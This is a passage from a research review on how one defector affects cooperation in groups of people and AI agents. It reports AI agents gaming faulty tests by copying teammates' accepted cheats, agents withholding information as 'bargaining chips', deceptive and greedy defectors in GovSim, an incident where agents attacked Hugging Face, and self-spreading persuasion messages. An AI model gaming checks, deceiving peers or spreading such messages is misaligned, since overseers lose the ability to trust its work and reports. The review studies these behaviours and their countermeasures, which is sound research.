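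An insider who keeps 20 tokens causes the same direct loss as an outsider who keeps 20. If the two behave alike, any difference in the harm they do must come from how the others react. People could withdraw more when an insider defects, because they expect more from their own group and are more disappointed when a member lets them down. They could also be more likely to imitate an insider, whose behaviour is better evidence of what the group accepts. Ouwerkerk's result fits both explanations. It also suggests that people might be less inclined to follow a defecting AI agent if they regard it as an outsider, but he compared human insiders and outsiders, not AI agents.

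### When does one free-rider matter most?

Neither de Oliveira and colleagues nor Angelovski and colleagues found that cooperation collapsed. Even in rounds 9 to 16, when the gap was widest, rings with two low-return members gave 2.33 tokens per game, compared with 3.18 in ordinary rings. In Ferguson and colleagues' game, a group could lose all its donors in one round, but under opt-out everyone was registered again at the start of the next. A free-rider had the least effect at the start and on people who didn't deal with them directly.

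The share of free-riders in a group seems to matter. In a group of three, one selfish member is already a third of the group. In *How many bad apples does it take to spoil the whole barrel?*, Kerr, Rumble and colleagues found that the threat of exclusion could offset the influence of a few selfish members, but not of many. The matching model in the previous section predicts that a single defector does much less harm in a large group, but none of these experiments varied group size to test this. *Conditional cooperation and group size* describes the earlier evidence on whether people cooperate more in larger groups as mixed, and that evidence concerns average cooperation rather than the effect of one defector.

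Members of a small group can react to a free-rider without seeing individual contributions. In the study by De Oliveira and colleagues, participants saw only their own earnings after each round, but they could work out from these how much the other two had given together. A participant who expected 40 tokens and got 20 would notice the shortfall.

Showing people what others do can also help. In Ferguson and colleagues' opt-in version, where everyone started as a non-donor, registration was about 7 points higher when choices were visible. Angelovski and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Bigoni and Suetens in which contributions fell more slowly when players learned more about what each person gave. People who can see others' choices can follow good examples as well as bad ones, so hiding contributions to limit a free-rider's influence could do a group more harm than good.

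The experiments may still understate the harm a determined free-rider can do. The selfish members in de Oliveira and colleagues' draft gave something in a third of their decisions, and Angelovski and colleagues' low-return members gave almost two-thirds as much as people in ordinary rings. The groups also had limited cooperation to lose. People in ordinary rings gave only 39% of their tokens, and three conditional cooperators who didn't know each other's types started by giving just under half. A harder test would start with a group close to full cooperation and include someone who never gives anything. Such a test is easier to set up with AI agents.

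## Do groups of AI agents stop cooperating when one of them defects?

Groups of AI agents can collapse when one member defects, but the evidence so far mostly shows direct loss, in which the defector takes so much that the group would fail even if nobody else changed their behavior. The main experiment, which Kulshreshtha and colleagues published in November 2025, comes closer to a hard test than the experiments with people did, because some of its groups cooperated fully when they had no defector.

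### One defector among four agents

The experiment used GovSim, the shared-resource simulation described earlier. In the fishing version that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) designed in *Cooperate or Collapse*, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see what each one caught and discuss it before the remaining fish double. Two other versions use the same arithmetic but replace the fish with grass for sheep or clean water in a river. A run lasts at most 12 months.

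Kulshreshtha and colleagues put four agents in GovSim and made one of them uncooperative in one of the six ways listed earlier. The figures for groups with a defector are averages over all six.

| Model | Months survived without a defector | Months survived with one defector | Runs lasting 12 months, without and with a defector | Average total catch per agent, without and with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
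| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 100%, 20% | 120, 55 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 100%, 0% | 120, 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 80%, 0% | 58, 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 20%, 0% | 51, 23 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 33%, 20% | 62, 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0%, 0% | 20, 20 |

The two best-performing models, both from OpenAI in 2025, sustained the resource for all 12 months in every cooperative run. The other four were already failing without a defector, so the abstract's statement that cooperative agents were perfectly stable is true of only two of the six models. Mistral 7B groups lasted only one month with or without a defector.

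The kind of defection made a large difference. In fishing runs with GPT-4.1-mini, the lake failed fastest when the defector was greedy or grabbed fish first, and lasted longer when the defector made false promises. The punishing agent did the least damage, because it took more only after another agent exceeded its limit. In one plan, it set the limit at 8 tons and threatened to take 40 tons a month permanently if anyone exceeded it. Four agents can safely take 12.5 tons each, and the cooperative GPT-4.1-mini agents averaged 10, so an agent that fished as it had in the cooperative runs would have triggered the punishment.

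Piatti and colleagues had already tested a milder defector with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four agents fished together for three months before a newcomer joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. These groups survived 6.6 months on average, compared with 9.3 for ordinary groups, and 33% of runs lasted all 12 months, compared with 53%. In one run, the newcomer caught a lot at first, then cut back after talking to the others. The defector in the 2025 experiment had less opportunity to cut back, because the system gave it new instructions every month.

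### Did the other three agents change?

In a fishery, withdrawal would mean that cooperators start taking more because someone else took too much. The lake can fail without it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, a 2026 paper that uses a variant of GovSim, gives the growth rule as an equation. With a fixed limit of 100 tons, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) has the stock develop like this:

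$$S_{t+1} = \min\left(100,\; 2\max[0,\, S_t - H_t]\right)$$

Here *S* is the stock at the start of a month and *H* is the total catch. A full lake stays full as long as the agents together take no more than 50 tons. If three of them take 10 each, the fourth can take 20 without doing any harm. Above that, the lake shrinks, and it shrinks faster every month because the missing fish don't breed. If the total catch stays at the same level above 50, the stock at the start of month *t* is

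$$S_t = 2H - (2H - 100)\,2^{\,t-1}$$

until the agents want more fish than the lake holds. The table applies this to three agents who never take more than 10 tons.

| Defector's monthly catch | Stock at the start of each month | Lake runs out in | Most that each of the others could take to keep the lake full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100, 100, 100, … | never | 10 |
| 21 | 100, 98, 94, 86, 70, 38 | month 6 | 9.7 |
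| 25 | 100, 90, 70, 30 | month 4 | 8.3 |
| 30 | 100, 80, 40 | month 3 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 100, 60 | month 2 | 3.3 |

Taking one ton too many each month is enough to empty the lake in month 6. The greedy plan that Kulshreshtha and colleagues give as an example takes 25 tons a month, which would empty it in month 4 even if the other three cooperated fully. So an average survival of five or six months is not evidence that anyone besides the defector stopped cooperating.

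The last column suggests that the other agents could have saved the lake by taking 8 tons each instead of 10, provided the defector stuck to 25 tons. Each would then have caught 96 tons over 12 months, compared with about 35 before the lake ran out. Even a selfish agent would have done better by fishing less to offset the defector's catch, however unfair that seems, whereas cooperators in the public goods game lose tokens by continuing to give to a free-rider.

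The published results don't give the other three agents' catches separately, but the averages allow a rough estimate. GPT-5-mini groups with a defector caught 55 tons per agent, with a Gini coefficient of 0.2 (a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same). If the three others caught equal amounts, the defector caught about 99 tons and each of them about 40. That is just under 7 tons a month, compared with 10 in the cooperative groups. The same calculation for GPT-4.1-mini gives about 5.5 tons a month. These figures are averages over six kinds of defection, and a nearly empty lake forces everyone to catch less in the final month. Still, they suggest that the other agents didn't respond by taking more, and may even have held back, though not enough to save the lake.

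The figures for overuse are harder to interpret. Kulshreshtha and colleagues measured the share of catches that exceeded the sustainable level. A lone defector makes a quarter of all catches, so it could have produced all the excessive catches in GPT-5-mini groups, where the share was 17%. The share was 34% for GPT-4.1-mini and 77% for Llama 3.3 70B, so other agents must have exceeded the level too. But they may not have changed their behaviour, because the sustainable level falls with the stock. An agent that keeps taking 10 tons as the stock shrinks will eventually take more than is sustainable.

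A defector does less direct harm when the group doesn't need everyone's contribution. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), four agents running Google's Gemma-3-12B chose between harvesting apples and cleaning in each of 30 rounds. Agents earned only by harvesting, but the shared resource deteriorated unless enough of them cleaned. When no one could send messages, an agent instructed to deceive and exploit the others earned 3.8 a round, while the three benevolent agents earned 2.1 each.

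The group as a whole did not suffer. It earned 10.2 a round, compared with 9.2 when the fourth agent was neutral (told only to maximise its own payoff). The neutral agent exploited the benevolent ones at least as well, earning 4.0. Even groups with three deceptive agents and one benevolent one earned 9.8. Some of the benevolent agents' cleaning was probably unnecessary, so the group lost little when a free-rider harvested instead. Total earnings in such a game are a very poor measure of how much the members cooperate.

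### Are AI agents conditional cooperators?

A defector can't lead other agents to give less if they ignore what others give. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether agents respond to others' contributions, using Qwen 2.5, a family of open models Alibaba released in 2024. Using the strategy method, Teo told each agent the others' average contribution and asked how many of 20 tokens it would contribute. The largest model responded about as strongly as human conditional cooperators do, and the smaller ones responded much less.

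In a group of four, these responses would produce a limited withdrawal. Suppose each agent gives a fixed amount plus *b* tokens for every token the others give on average. One permanent zero then lowers the level at which the other three settle by a proportion of

$$1 - \frac{1-b}{1-\tfrac{2}{3}b}$$

| Model, by billions of parameters | Extra tokens given for each extra token from the others (*b*) | Predicted fall in the cooperators' contributions |
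|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.12–0.23 | 4–9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25–0.34 | 10–15% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.47–0.70 | 23–44% |

The ranges cover different settings for how random the model's answers are. For comparison, Fischbacher and Gächter's students gave 0.55 tokens once the free-riders are left out, which would mean a fall of 29%. Losing a quarter of its contributions on top of the defector's share is a large loss for a group, but none of these falls is a collapse.

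However, the agents may not play the way they answer such questions. When Teo had them play ten rounds, their average contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round at every model size, while people's contributions in the same game fell by 0.91. The 32B model almost always gave its usual amount in the last round, even when the prompt made clear which round was the last. Teo concludes that the agents are "static" players, who pick a level of cooperation suited to the type of game and keep to it.

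That conclusion goes somewhat further than the results. Conditional cooperators will also give more over time if they start below the level at which they would settle. In a group of identical agents with no defector, the agents have little to react to. The rising contributions show that these models lack the steady decline seen in people, but they don't show how the models would treat a member who always gave nothing.

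Contributions do fall in experiments with other models. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), groups of three agents running GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large played ten rounds, knowing when the game would end. In each round, each agent either contributed 10 or kept it. About 40–60% contributed at first. Cooperation then declined, more steeply with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones, and by the last rounds the three agents mostly made the same choice.

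This looks like withdrawal, and Huynh and colleagues suggest that agents reading Vietnamese prompts interpreted early free-riding more pessimistically. But the agents were three copies of one model, reading the same history and counting down to the same final round, so they could have made the same choice without responding to each other. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it never varied only the other agents' behavior.

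Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested the effect of adding cooperators rather than defectors. Some groups of ten included one or two bots that always gave everything, and the remaining agents ran GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Without a bot, agents started by giving about 55% of their wealth, and by the main estimate the share then fell by 3.1 percentage points a round. One bot reduced this decline by 2.9 points, and with two bots the share rose slightly.

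So these agents clearly respond to others. At the start, one bot raises the average of an agent's nine companions by about 5 points, but after nine rounds the agents were giving about 26 points more than they would have without it. Exact matchers starting at 55% would have risen by about 29 points. By the same logic, a bot that always gave nothing would bring exact matchers down from 55% to about 19%. Hu and colleagues did not test such a bot, and agents may not respond to bad examples as they do to good ones. They also report that agents with two bots in their group gave less relative to what they expected from others, which suggests some took advantage of the bots' generosity.

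The effect of the bots' good example didn't last, either. After ten rounds, each agent played once more with nine strangers and no bots, carrying over only a summary of its beliefs. Agents that had played with the bots gave no more than agents that hadn't. If a bad example works the same way, moving agents to a new group might reverse the drop in cooperation that a defector caused.

The newest evidence comes from pairs of agents. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,000 ten-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma played by Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano. Four of the models cooperated more often after their partner had cooperated than after it had defected, while Qwen3 cooperated less often. In all five, an agent's own previous move predicted its next move better than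 its partner's previous move did, though only slightly better for Claude.

An agent that mostly repeats its own choices would react slowly to a defector. In a larger group it would probably react even less, since the defector is only one of several other members. But Han and colleagues also show that these measurements are unstable. Multiplying all the penalties in the game by the same number doesn't change the incentives, yet it made Grok's cooperation rate vary between 27% and 91%. Grok and Qwen3 also cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. A researcher who tries to create a defector by writing "You are selfish" in an agent's prompt therefore has to check that the agent actually defects.

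### Defection that nobody asked for

Agents sometimes fail to cooperate even when they lose nothing by cooperating. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten agents 20 rounds to complete tasks. Each task required four pieces of information out of 100. The agents started with different pieces, and a public directory listed who held what. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece and kept its own copy, and all ten were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. The setup is close to the support desk described earlier, except that sharing takes no time.

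All ten agents in a group ran the same model. Agents that followed the obvious plan (request what you need, send what others request, submit finished tasks) completed 204 tasks. To separate unwillingness from inability, Yadav and colleagues also ran the experiment with half of the exchange automated. In one version, the system made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them. In the other, the system answered every request and the agents had to make them. These are the results as a share of the 204 tasks:

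| Model | Ordinary version | Agents only answer requests | System answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5-mini did nearly everything right when the system shared information for them, but very little right when the group depended on them to share it. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information well but handled its own requests and submissions badly. The eight models, all released by 2025, showed no clear link between capability and cooperation, but eight is too few to rule one out.

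The agents' private notes support the idea that some agents withheld information deliberately. Yadav and colleagues found that 39% of o3's notes contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, though the task involved no trading. One agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". They found no such plans in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The evidence that o3-mini withheld information deliberately is weaker. Its agents answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version, so their poor result with automated requests may be due more to how many requests arrived than to unwillingness.

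Small changes helped a good deal. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of what a completed task earned, almost tripled o3's output to about 100 tasks. Spelling out the obvious plan doubled GPT-5-mini's output to about 157. Hiding the other agents' earnings helped most of the weaker models but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by about 15%, perhaps because it had used that information to coordinate.

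Every agent in a group ran the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how one uncooperative agent would affect nine helpful ones, but the effect can be estimated from its rules. If each agent starts with 10 pieces, about 35% of tasks need at least one piece that only the withholding agent has. An agent works on two tasks at a time and gets a new one only when it submits an old one. Unless a helpful agent can drop blocked tasks, it will eventually have two and be unable to continue. The nine helpful agents would then finish about 33 tasks together instead of about 180, while the withholding agent would still finish its 20. All of this is direct loss, and most of it comes from the rule for assigning new tasks, which whoever sets up the system could change.

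Low cooperation without a planted defector is also common among open models, which anyone can download and run. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 of them, including 2026 releases such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. The models came close to the best outcome for everyone in only 2.4% of cases in a public goods game and 0.5% in a game about a shared resource. Versions that reason before answering were, on average, no less cooperative than versions that don't, unlike the early reasoning model that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested.

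The same models did much better in a game where the lowest effort determined everyone's payoff, coming close to the best outcome in 64% of cases. Each player chose an effort from 0 to 10 and earned twice the lowest effort in the group, minus their own. If nine players choose 10 and one chooses 0, the nine end up with -10 points each. A single slacker can therefore do a lot of damage, but a player gains nothing by slacking when everyone else works hard, so a defector would have to be confused, faulty or hostile. In public goods games, by contrast, many of these models cooperate little to begin with, so a defector has little cooperation to disrupt.

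Whether agents free-ride can also depend on the model or their roles. In *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, contributions earned nothing until the group had passed a threshold. Agents running Qwen2.5-7B began to free-ride and never reached the threshold, while agents running Llama3-8B did reach it. Both are small models from 2024. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gave four agents a shared pool of $120 that regrew like the lake in GovSim. Agents with equal power kept the pool nearly full, but the pool collapsed earlier and more often as power became more unequal.

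### Would a larger group be safer?

The matching model described earlier predicts that one defector matters much less in a large group. Most of the experiments with AI agents used between two and ten agents, so they can't confirm this, and their results may not hold for groups of hundreds.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a naming game in groups of very different sizes. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, and both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. To simulate thousands of agents with less computation, Flint and colleagues measured how likely each of four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) was to choose each word for every possible memory, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

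Larger groups were more predictable. With one pair of words, groups of three GPT-4o agents agreed on the same favourite 60% of the time. This rose to 72% with ten agents, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. With another pair, Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. You could not have predicted what a large group would do from a single agent or a very small group.

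The naming game has no free-riders, since everyone gains by matching. In a public goods game, an agent gains by giving less than the others, so group size might have a different effect. As in the naming game, though, a slight tendency repeated over many encounters could decide what a large group does. If agents are slightly more inclined to follow a defector than a contributor, that could easily go undetected in an experiment with four agents. Kumar and colleagues found no clear effect of group size on cooperation, but they tried only a narrow range of sizes and did not plant a defector. Testing the prediction would take groups of, say, 4, 16 and 256 agents, each with and without one member that never contributes.

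## Do AI agents copy a rule violation they have seen?

Many AI agents copy a rule violation they have seen, and some models do so almost every time. An agent only has to see that somebody broke a rule and that it worked. It can copy the violation without being disappointed or having anyone to retaliate against, unlike in withdrawal, where cooperators give less because others let them down.

People also copy rule violations. *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following* describes an experiment in which 7,033 online participants were asked to take one path through a Y-shaped maze and had a strong incentive to take the other. Seeing examples of rule-breaking made participants more likely to break the rule, although overall compliance stayed high. The effect was the same whether or not the rule-breaker belonged to the participant's own group, in contrast to Ouwerkerk's result for public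 goods problems. Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022), in *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*, studied a non-strategic setting, so participants had no reason to retaliate or build a reputation. Participants without social proximity to their peers followed only bad examples, while those with it followed both good and bad ones.

### A task that honest agents have to fail

Vaid looked for the same thing among AI agents in 17 experiments, with designs and main analyses fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played. The programming problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). Each problem had one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to get around the test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

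In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted. The system usually labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Under this labelling, the record always showed honest code as rejected and successful cheats as accepted.

Cheating in these experiments is only partly like free-riding, because each agent worked on its own copy of the problem and an agent that cheated took nothing from its teammates. The experiments can therefore separate copying a violation from withdrawing cooperation in response to one, which is hard to do in the token games. But they don't show whether agents would copy a member who kept tokens the others were counting on. An agent that left a blank note at the support desk would both break a rule and fail to contribute.

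### How much difference does one cheat make?

The earlier cheating rates, 7% for agents working alone and 94% for those that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, are for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model Vaid used in most of the experiments. Among team agents that saw only honest work, 4% cheated.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of the teammate, because team agents were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were told this, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else's code. The instruction also explains why 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. In the comparison within teams, agents weren't randomly assigned to see a cheat, so teams where nobody had cheated may have been working on problems where cheating was less tempting.

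A later experiment avoided both problems by planting a fixed number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For all three models, the first cheat produced at least four-fifths of the total increase. These agents were responding to a single example rather than matching an average, as conditional cooperators do.

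### Permission or a working method?

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take the accepted label as permission, or they may learn from the teammate's code a method that works where every honest attempt fails. Several experiments with gpt-5.6-luna help separate these explanations, though the agents' circumstances also differed in other ways.

| What the agents saw | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
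| No cheat, and no statement about what gets accepted | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| No cheat, but a statement that passing code gets accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, without labels or the statement | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A teammate's accepted cheat, with the statement | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The second row is good evidence that permission can lead agents to cheat. Nobody had shown these agents how to cheat, yet almost half did so once they knew that passing was enough. But seeing a cheat with no sign of approval had an even larger effect, and most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected".

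An unlabelled cheat doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the method, however, because it also shows that a teammate was willing to use it. Vaid came closer by giving lone agents a working cheat without saying who wrote it, which raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Presenting the same code as a teammate's accepted work made no further difference, which counts against the permission explanation. How the cheat is written may also matter. In another experiment, 48 of 84 agents copied cheats that real agents had written, but only 11 of 84 copied cheats that the experimenters had written.

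Withdrawing the approval reduced copying somewhat. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. A note that the test was faulty roughly halved copying by gpt-4.1 (86% to 44%) and gpt-5.6-terra (61% to 32%), but gpt-5.6-luna's rate only fell from 95% to 81%. Perhaps some agents had taken the accepted cheat as a sign that the client wanted the strange answer. If so, they had misunderstood the task and were not looking for permission to break a rule.

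Agents that copied a cheat that had been accepted often gave that acceptance as their reason. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". In the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, at least one agent cited its peers' conduct as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that it is unclear how much this influenced the agents, because they were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

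A model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour, so Vaid also examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was permitted, agents scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, and on these figures most of the apparent sense of permission came from seeing the cheat itself.

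*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models on a purchasing task where agents could see how to break the rule without learning it from a peer. The models were given an environmental rule and a list of suppliers, on which those with the required certificate cost nearly twice as much. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two models, by 41 and 28 percentage points, though some of the others already complied so rarely that they had little room to fall. News that a peer had been fined had a larger effect, raising one model's compliance from 8% to 92%. For most of these models, learning that a peer had gone unpunished was weaker encouragement than Vaid's accepted label, so approval may matter more than the absence of punishment.

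Neither explanation accounts for another of Vaid's results. When agents saw that six honest teammates had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, while none of the agents with an empty record did. The agents who cheated had seen only that honest work failed, with no example of cheating and no sign that anyone approved of it.

### Does the cheating carry over to new work?

Agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted on one problem were more likely to cheat on a second, even though the record for the second problem was empty. When both problems came in the same conversation, 70% of these agents cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. Many had probably cheated on the first problem themselves, so they may have been repeating their own behaviour rather than still copying the teammate.

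The effect mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. 39% of fresh agents cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if it hadn't. Starting a new conversation may remove much of the effect, as long as the new agent can't see the old cheats.

### One cheater among 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating would spread. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, leaving 191 free to choose. In some networks the honest agents stayed silent, and in others they posted warnings that the test was faulty.

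When the honest agents were silent, 11% of the free agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Cheating spread somewhat further when links were random than when an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours (34% against 26%), but the experiment was too small to tell whether the pattern of links matters.

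The planted cheater probably didn't start most of this cheating. In the first round after it cheated, about 21 of the 191 agents in each network (11%) cheated too, but only its six neighbours could have seen it cheat. At least 15 of the 21 must have started for another reason, most likely because they saw honest code fail. Vaid ran no networks without a planted cheater, so we can't tell how much of the final 30% was due to that one agent. The experiment is better evidence that cheating spreads between neighbours than that one cheater can corrupt a large network.

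The result also depended on which problem the agents worked on. Going by the published counts, eight of the networks worked on one problem and four on another. On the second problem, nobody cheated in 3,055 submissions, despite the planted cheater. If Vaid included those agents in the comparison between neighbours, they would have lowered the 2% figure and made the contrast look larger than it was on the first problem.

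Even so, imitation could be more dangerous than withdrawal in a large group. In the matching model described earlier, one free-rider's effect is diluted when members respond to the average of 256 people. But an agent that copies a cheat breaks the rule just as fully, and its own neighbours can then copy it.

### When does copying grow, and when does it die out?

Some of Vaid's results depend on honest work having no chance of success. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used programming problems that agents could solve honestly but whose automatic grader they could also fool. They trained two small open models until both often cheated. They then gave other agents three, five or ten passing submissions from one of the cheating models as examples of a teammate's work. The examples came from problems other than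 the ones the agents had to solve, so the agents couldn't reuse the answers.

To study longer spread, Hu and colleagues built chains in which each agent learned from the passing work of the agent before it. Suppose a small share *x* of that work consists of cheats. An agent shown *k* examples has a chance of about *kx* of seeing one. Let *θ* be the probability that it cheats after seeing exactly one, and *u* the probability that it passes when it has seen none. The share of cheats in the next agent's passing work is then roughly

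$$x_{t+1} \approx \frac{k\theta}{u}\,x_t$$

Cheating grows if *kθ*/*u* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose each agent sees five examples and has a 10% chance of copying a single cheat. If it can pass 90% of the problems honestly, the factor is 0.56, and a 1% share of cheats falls to about 0.2% after three steps. If it can pass only 30%, the factor is 1.67, and the same 1% grows to about 4.6%. The agents are equally willing to copy in both cases, but easier problems produce more honest successes, so cheats make up a smaller share of the successes.

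The experiments fitted this pattern. Across all the problems, honest work that passed generally diluted the cheats. But on hard problems, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had gone, and in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents it increased. The comments in those agents' code also justified the cheat more often and more persuasively as it was passed along, so a later agent could receive a better argument for cheating than the first one had.

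When one of the cheating models wrote plans for other agents, those agents sometimes carried out the cheats it proposed, even though the model had been trained only to write code. Agents given plans by an ordinary model almost never cheated.

### Some models hardly copy at all

Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, was the clear exception in Vaid's experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted, so its true cheating rate on this task is unlikely to be above about 4%. It had found the problem, so it probably didn't refrain from cheating because it was unable to cheat.

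Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking of the two companies' models. The table shows how often agents cheated on their first attempt, depending on which of two kinds of cheat they had seen. The ranges cover three to ten examples.

| Model shown the examples | Cheat that looked like ordinary testing code | Cheat that looked out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69–77% | 15–28% |
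| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52–85% | 15–19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9–41% | 9–16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15–17% | 8–12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | under 1% | under 1% |

Opus 4.7 is older than Opus 5.5, so Anthropic may have trained later models to resist better. The tasks also differ. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a cheat only if a stricter grader failed it, so an honest solution to the problem could not count as one. GPT-5.5 looked much less resistant when its first attempt failed and it had to try again. It then cheated in 15% of cases after seeing three examples of the more ordinary-looking cheat, and in 25% after seeing ten. Honest attempts always fail in Vaid's task, which may help explain why OpenAI's models did so badly there.

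It doesn't explain everything, since Claude Opus 5 cheated in over 40% of cases after a failed attempt in the same experiment. Vaid's instructions also let agents stop and report the fault instead of cheating, and Opus 5.5 did so every time. Hu and colleagues point out that some weaker models may copy little because they can't recognise the cheat or make it work. A model's rate in one of these experiments is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in the other.

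### Warnings and reviewers

Honest agents can slow the spread of cheating by warning others. In Vaid's networks, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds when the honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. But planted honest agents made up a quarter of each network, so an agent had one or two among its six neighbours on average. A real team may have fewer members who are certain to notice a violation and willing to mention it.

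In smaller teams, a warning in the team chat worked much better if it came before the system accepted the teammate's cheat. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. A second warning also helped. With one unlabelled cheat among six teammates' submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one and 2 after two. A chat message from the cheater praising the cheat had no effect. An honest agent's note in the shared record also had no effect, and 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, so a warning has to appear where agents pay attention to it.

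Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied a different kind of spread, which was much easier to stop. They used a language model to write and refine messages that would persuade agents to adopt a belief or carry out an action, and to pass the message on. In one setting, agents met in pairs and then forgot the conversation, so the message could survive only in their files. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped the transmission, even when the researchers refined the messages to get around it. Some warned agents also persuaded the sender to delete the message.

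Harmful messages spread less well than harmless ones, and agents with a task to do were less susceptible than idle ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. Their result doesn't make Vaid's less worrying, though. A message that asks an agent to rewrite its own instructions and recruit others is easy to recognise once someone has described the trick, but a cheat in a shared record is harder to spot because it contains no request and looks like a colleague's finished work.

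Catching a cheat doesn't necessarily stop other agents from copying it. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all labelled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

Hu and colleagues tested whether reviewers could keep cheats out of the finished work. Asking agents to check their own code reduced cheating in every model tested, though most still cheated sometimes. Separate reviewers blocked most cheats but also rejected some honest solutions. Most of these reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the automatic tests, so a visible pass can mislead reviewers as well as encourage agents to copy a cheat. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. Removing rejected cheats from the record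 might also help, but Vaid left that for future experiments.

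## What happens when the defector is an AI agent in a group of people?

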